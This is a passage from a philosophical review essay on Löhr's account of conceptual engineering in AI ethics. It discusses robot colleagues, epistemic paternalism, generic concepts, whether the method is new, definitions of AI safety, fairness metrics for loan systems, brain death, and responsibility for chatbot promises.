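3. **Design requirements.** They turn the result into requirements on the concept. They might find that a real colleague has to be responsible for the good and bad things that happen when she deals with people. Robots are not yet morally responsible agents, so either "colleague" does not apply to them or people need a new concept, "robot-colleague", with some of the functions of the old one.
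4. **Testing.** The researchers present the new concept to the stakeholders and ask whether they are satisfied with it and want to use it.

The stakeholder and testing phases are empirical, but de Donato-Rodríguez mentions no interviews, surveys or trials and instead describes what such research would involve and might discover. The case therefore illustrates the method but provides no evidence about what care workers or patients think of robot colleagues.

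Data from stakeholders would probably not have settled the outcome anyway, because the outcome depends on the requirement that a colleague be morally responsible. If care workers want to protect patients from harm, it follows fairly directly that somebody should answer for a robot's mistakes. It doesn't follow that the robot should, since the hospital or the manufacturer could do so. To derive the requirement from the care workers' value, Löhr and Veluwenkamp would need an argument about what colleagues owe one another, and they couldn't get that from a survey.

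"Robot-colleague" would also need consequences of its own, beyond the functions it keeps from "colleague". Someone has to settle whether a nurse may leave a patient alone with the robot, whether she must report its errors as she would a human colleague's, and whether the hospital may count it as staff when it plans a shift. Nurses and managers may well disagree about staffing, and if they do, asking whether the stakeholders are satisfied will not produce a single answer.

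### Changing other people's concepts

At the adoption step, the activist deals with people who may never have asked for a new concept. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, argues that some conceptual engineers are paternalistic towards such people, because they try to improve how others think without consulting them, relying on assumptions about how their minds work. These engineers resemble a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation and deliberately tells him that he has a 99 per cent chance of survival rather than a 1 per cent chance of dying. Since she could have openly given him her recommendation and her reasons, he could reasonably feel that she had intruded on his control over his own beliefs. Kitsik counts this as a reason against such practices, though other reasons may outweigh it.

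Arguing openly for a concept is fine on this view because the audience can refuse it, and Haslanger did only that. Kitsik's worry applies to strategies such as Rachel Sterken's, which is to talk as if the word already had the desired meaning, and Christian Nimtz's, which is to convince only the few people to whom other speakers defer. Löhr's activist could argue openly, by defending a concept of friendship on a podcast, or she could use the kind of strategy that worries Kitsik, by helping to make a film in which robots are friends and hoping that viewers pick up the habit.

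Löhr writes that adoption should ideally have democratic legitimation and avoid conceptual paternalism. He doesn't explain how, and his next sentence is about the activist's need to use power effectively. He could point out that Kitsik discusses only concepts as psychological entities, whereas his activist tries to change social norms. This would not help him much, because people who follow new norms of speech may come to think differently too, which is often the reason for changing the norms.

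A better defence is that if ethicists do not shape people's concepts, others will, such as the companies that sell love robots. Kitsik considers a general version of this defence and replies that conceptual engineers can instead teach people how concepts affect their thinking, and then offer alternatives with reasons. This is slower, and it is hard to reach a whole population with arguments. Even so, a company's advertising mainly gives ethicists a reason to argue back in public, but does not by itself show that they may influence people without consulting them.

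An activist may be unable to revise some concepts even after consulting everyone. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, distinguishes, as a matter of degree, between specific concepts, which have a fairly definite function in one context, and generic ones such as freedom, responsibility and control, which people use in many contexts for many purposes. In the design of self-driving cars, people use the concept of control to reduce risk and establish who is responsible, so an engineer can check a new definition against those functions. But people also use "control" to evaluate institutions in democratic theory, and engineers use it to describe how they keep a system's output within acceptable limits, so no single function could guide a redesign of the concept in general.

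Generic concepts are also closely linked to many others, so van de Poel thinks that revising one in isolation is either impossible or harmful. A revision would be hard to get adopted, because it would affect many practices at once and much of what people mean by such a word is tacit. It is also unclear who has the authority to make the change. Ronald Dworkin proposed a concept of liberty that would not conflict with justice, and Bernard Williams objected that this suppressed a real political disagreement. The same objection could undermine Löhr's test of success, because an ethicist who seeks reflective equilibrium will want to remove such tensions, which can be a mistake if Williams is right.

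Löhr's 2023 paper predates this argument but answers part of it. In his procedure, the ethicist considers the whole conceptual scheme from the start and the engineer has to predict the effects on other concepts, so he does not recommend revising a concept in isolation. The ethicist can also decide against introducing a concept if people resist it too strongly. Löhr addresses authority only in the remark about democratic legitimation, which is very little for a word as important as "person".

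Van de Poel thinks the Harvard committee behind the concept of brain death succeeded because it designed a specific concept for decisions about comatose patients and organ transplants, and did not try to redefine the generic concepts of life and death. "Robot-colleague" looks like a similar proposal, since a hospital could adopt it on its own wards without changing what "colleague" means elsewhere. "Person" and "friend" are much more like "life" and "death". Van de Poel argues that the engineering metaphor stops working for generic concepts, and that anyone who wants to change them has to intervene socially and politically in a whole repertoire of concepts.

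## Whether the method is new, and how the paper was received, 2023 to 2026

Löhr concludes at the end of his 2023 paper that the procedure he has laid out isn't new to the ethics of AI. Ethicists of AI have probably been doing conceptual engineering all along, and the label merely acknowledges this.

Löhr gives two reasons to doubt that the method is new. His test of success, reflective equilibrium, is an old method in ethics, and ethicists of AI already argue about where words should apply and what the consequences would be. For example, one says that "person" should cover certain robots because this would have good results and fit our principles, and another replies that it would conflict with those principles or with other things we value. Löhr sees such a debate as an attempt to reach some kind of equilibrium, whatever the participants call it.

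Löhr raises an objection to his own argument. He has complained that many ethicists of AI propose only application conditions, which seems to conflict with his claim that they have been following his method all along. He replies that they settle the consequences tacitly, as Nyholm does for robot colleagues.

The reply works if the question is what these ethicists are committed to, even if they have not thought about it. But a method is normally something people follow, and it is odd to say that an ethicist has a method for designing consequences she overlooked. It would be more accurate to say that ethicists of AI have been doing conceptual engineering all along, often badly. Löhr comes close to saying this when he writes that they now have the opportunity to do things "properly".

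### Analysis and metaphysics as constraints

Many ethicists of AI would deny that they do conceptual engineering. They would say they are describing our concept of friendship, for example, or finding out what friendship is. Löhr replies that both projects are conceptual engineering under a constraint. Conceptual analysts want a concept as close as possible to the ordinary one, and realists want one that matches real divisions in nature.

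After this move, it is hard to see what could count against his verdict. The description now fits every possible paper, so it doesn't tell us much about any of them. An ethicist counts as a conceptual engineer whether she proposes a new concept of friendship, defends the old one, or says she doesn't care about concepts and only wants to know whether a robot can be a friend.

Some work would still not count as conceptual engineering. For example, a linguist who reports how people use "friend" and recommends nothing has not proposed a concept. If much of the ethics of AI consisted of such reports, Löhr would be wrong about the field, but he can reasonably answer that ethicists usually do recommend something.

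The realist's position is harder to accommodate. Suppose the constraint is that only a being that can care about someone counts as a friend. Somebody then has to find out whether a particular robot can care, because no engineer can settle that by design. Löhr's redescription assigns this question to the conceptual ethicist but makes it no easier to answer. Philosophers of AI had turned to conceptual engineering partly to avoid such questions.

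Löhr still thinks the result is good news. He argues that a dispute about how to use "friend" is far from trivial, even if a critic might call it merely verbal, because people will owe or expect loyalty depending on how it ends. He also hopes that ethicists who realise they are recommending concepts will state their assumptions, study the values of the people affected and check whether a proposal works. This advice is sensible whether or not the method is new.

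### Four ways of not being new

Sękowski and Landes (2024) argue in *Conceptual engineering is old news* that whether conceptual engineering is new depends on what the question means. They set aside coining technical terms, which philosophers have obviously always done, and ask whether philosophers have long been revising existing concepts. They distinguish four claims, which need different evidence.

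| Reading | Claim | Evidence needed | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Past philosophers meant to revise concepts | What they wrote about their aims, in published work, letters or diaries | True of some authors, going back more than a century |
| Descriptive interpretive | One can coherently read their texts as revising concepts | A reading that nothing in the text contradicts | True of a very wide range of texts |
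| Normative interpretive | It is worth reading many texts in this way | Examples in which the reading is useful | Plausible, but the benefit depends on the reader's interests |
| Consumer | Readers' concepts changed because of the texts | Comparisons of readers before and after | Almost no direct evidence |

Their best example of a producer is the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz. In 1905 he wrote that philosophers had no ready-made thing called "cause" to analyse, so they would have to construct the concept. If the result clashed with everyday speech, people would have to break the habit of calling certain things causes.

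The descriptive interpretive reading requires much less. In an example from the philosopher Robinson, Tom sprinkles peanuts on his neighbour's dinner, wrongly believing that the man has a deadly allergy to them. The neighbour enjoys his meal, but Robinson says we can still call Tom's behaviour cruel. James Andow reads this as a proposal to use a concept of cruelty that doesn't require harm. Robinson may simply have meant that Tom is cruel, but the wording allows Andow's reading, which is enough for the descriptive claim.

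Löhr cannot rely on the producer reading, because he accepts that many ethicists of AI see themselves as analysts or realists. The descriptive reading is too weak for him. Authors never state all their assumptions, so a reader can find conceptual revision almost anywhere, and it would not follow that ethicists had been doing it. He needs the normative interpretive reading, which fits his remark that describing the ethics of AI as conceptual engineering can make more sense of the field. To support it, he would have to show from particular works that this description reveals something their authors' own descriptions miss. He does this for Nyholm, where it exposes an undefended assumption about consequences. One case is weak support for a claim about a whole field, and even many such cases would show only that the description is useful, which is a weaker claim than "We have been doing this all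 along."

Sękowski and Landes also distinguish revisionary arguments from traditional ones, a distinction that Löhr gives up. On the traditional view, they write, thought experiments also tell us how we ought to think, insofar as we want our concepts to reflect reality. An argument is distinctively revisionary when it appeals to something else, such as a moral or political aim. By that standard, a realist who requires only that concepts match the divisions in nature is not doing anything distinctive of conceptual engineering.

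The consumer reading matters less for Löhr's verdict than for his activist, who hopes to change people's concepts with books and articles. Bartosz Maćkiewicz and colleagues collected students' responses to ten thought experiments at seven points during their undergraduate degrees. After a first-semester course in epistemology, the responses changed markedly and lastingly on two kinds of case in which someone's well-founded belief is true only by luck. The students' concept of knowledge may have changed, but the researchers thought that the students had picked up beliefs about which answers were correct. An activist who found that her readers had started calling chatbots friends would face the same ambiguity.

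### The case for a new method

Manuel Gustavo Isaac takes the opposite view. In *The Hallmark Problem*, a talk for a seminar at St Andrews, Isaac (2021) conceded that on some accounts it is hard to see what is new about conceptual engineering. He proposed to take the word "engineering" at face value and analyse what engineering involves. His article on the problem came out in 2025 in the same special issue as Löhr and Veluwenkamp's. As de Donato-Rodríguez summarises it, Isaac argues that conceptual engineering is a radically innovative method. On his account, what the engineer works on must have a function, and she must have criteria for measuring whether the change improves how it performs that function. The process is flexible and iterative, but someone guides it deliberately towards a goal.

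Löhr's procedure has most of these features, including the repeated steps, but it lacks the measurement. An ethicist using reflective equilibrium has no scale for measuring whether one concept of friendship performs better than another.

If Isaac's standard is right, most past work in the ethics of AI was not conceptual engineering. Löhr could accept this with little change to his view, because he uses the term for a looser practice. Their disagreement is largely about which practice deserves the name. Isaac shows what would be new about a discipline that deserved the word "engineering", but he would need examples to show that philosophers have such a discipline. Löhr's own ideal includes empirical testing, which brings it closer to Isaac's standard than to the articles that Löhr says already follow the method.

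### Who has taken up the paper

No sustained reply to Löhr's paper seems to have appeared by December 2026. Philosophers working on related questions tend to cite his other papers or none of his work. Sękowski and Landes discuss nearly the same question a year later without citing him. De Donato-Rodríguez lists two of his other works among the recent literature on the nature of conceptual engineering, but not this one.

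The pattern continues with Eloïse Soulier, who studies how our choice of concepts shapes the digital world, according to her University of Hamburg profile. In *Should we speak of machine agency?*, published in March 2026, she argues against extending the concept of agency to machines. She lists several of Löhr's works, but not the 2023 paper. On Löhr's account, arguing against extending a word is as much a conceptual proposal as arguing for it, and must also address what people would infer or demand if they called a machine an agent. The ethicists who objected to talk of "digital minds" in 2023 were worried about such an inference.

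Löhr's argument has received so little direct discussion that the citations don't show whether philosophers accept it. It is more informative to look at how people now practise conceptual engineering on AI, and whether they do what he recommends.

### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, adopt Cappelen's definition of conceptual engineering as "assessing and improving our representational devices". They do not cite Löhr. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The field would include work on biased algorithms and privacy as well as catastrophes, but would leave out some ethical research, such as work on whether those who use AI to govern others have legitimate power.

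They compare this definition with two narrower ones. One restricts the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They say a good concept should explain what unites the field's central research programmes and help to reduce harm. The catastrophic definition does badly on the first criterion because most technical work uses existing models and applies to ordinary harms too. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in its training data. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

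Although Harding and Kirk-Giannini talk of representational devices, their approach is close to what Löhr asks for. They say that a concept does not directly help or harm anyone, but matters through decisions about funding and about whom policymakers consult. They also say that if their concept is adopted, researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same venues, and AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

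Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that the broad definition would reduce harm is less convincing. They compare an imagined research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent with communities that first exclude some projects. The first would very likely prevent more harm, but it is less clear that a new definition would make anyone rank projects that way. They report that many researchers already endorse something like the broad definition when describing their field, but use a narrower one in practice. If so, these researchers need new habits and incentives more than a new definition, and bringing about those changes is a job for Löhr's activist.

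### Choosing a measure of fairness

An impact assessment of an AI system has to turn words such as "fair" into numbers. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A 80 would repay a loan, in group B 50 would, and the bank's system identifies them perfectly. If the bank lends only to those people, nobody defaults, but it approves 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. If it raises the approval rate for group B to 80 per cent, it lends to 30 people who would not repay. The false positive rate, here the share of non-payers who get a loan, is then 60 per cent in group B and zero in group A. The bank can equalise both rates only by turning away people in group A who would repay or by making bad loans there too.

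Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, treat the choice of a metric as conceptual engineering. They start by asking what function the concept serves. They say the function of fairness is to guide how people deal with one another and to promote harmony and trust. The assessor then picks the specific interpretation of the concept that best serves this function in the given setting, and derives a metric from it.

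Their loan example uses John Rawls's conception of justice, which holds that inequalities must benefit the worst-off most. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that equalising approval rates can leave a disadvantaged group worse off, because defaults harm borrowers so much. A Rawlsian should therefore equalise false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, missing an illness may be the most harmful mistake, which would call for a different metric. In hiring, Rawls's demand for equal opportunity comes first, so the assessor should check whether an applicant's social background affects the decision.

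This is conceptual engineering with a practical result, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp go further than Löhr in showing how to get from a value to something an auditor can calculate. But their two phases produce only application conditions, in numerical form. They choose the metric by its effects on borrowers and don't say what follows once an auditor has called the system fair. Löhr would want them to state in the proposal itself whether the bank may then use the system without human review, and whether a rejected applicant can still complain of unfair treatment. Their example also resembles Nyholm's borrowed definition of a colleague, because they admit to adopting Rawls's conception for its influence and don't defend it by appeal to the function of fairness. They do cite Löhr, but for a paper he wrote with Michel on conceptual engineering and theories of the mind.

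### Brain death again

Hopster and Löhr used brain death as an example of a new concept that restored order after a disruptive technology. In *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, Halsband (2025) returns to the case and argues that philosophers often overstate how well conceptual engineering can resolve such disruptions, and that a new concept can guide people again only if it addresses the underlying moral considerations. A family who learn that a patient is "brain dead", for example, may still want to know why that makes it permissible to take his organs.

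Halsband uses reflective equilibrium to connect conceptual engineering with moral reasoning. Löhr would probably say this connection is unnecessary, because moral reasoning is already part of conceptual ethics and he also judges proposals by reflective equilibrium. The warning still applies to anyone who thinks a well-designed definition can replace a moral argument.

### Responsibility for what chatbots say

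Löhr's later work deals with responsibility for what chatbots say, and with what he calls speech act responsibility gaps. A speech act is something people do by speaking, such as promising or giving advice. Suppose (the example is not Löhr's) that a bank's chatbot promises a customer a lower interest rate. If a clerk had made the promise, the customer could hold the clerk or the bank to it. But no employee made it, and the chatbot cannot answer for it, so there seems to be a responsibility gap like the one that arises when an autonomous weapon kills civilians.

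The question follows naturally from the 2023 paper, in which Löhr described language as a system of entitlements and commitments. If the customer is entitled to rely on what she was told, somebody must be committed to honouring it. A court could assign that commitment to the bank without deciding whether a chatbot can really make a promise.
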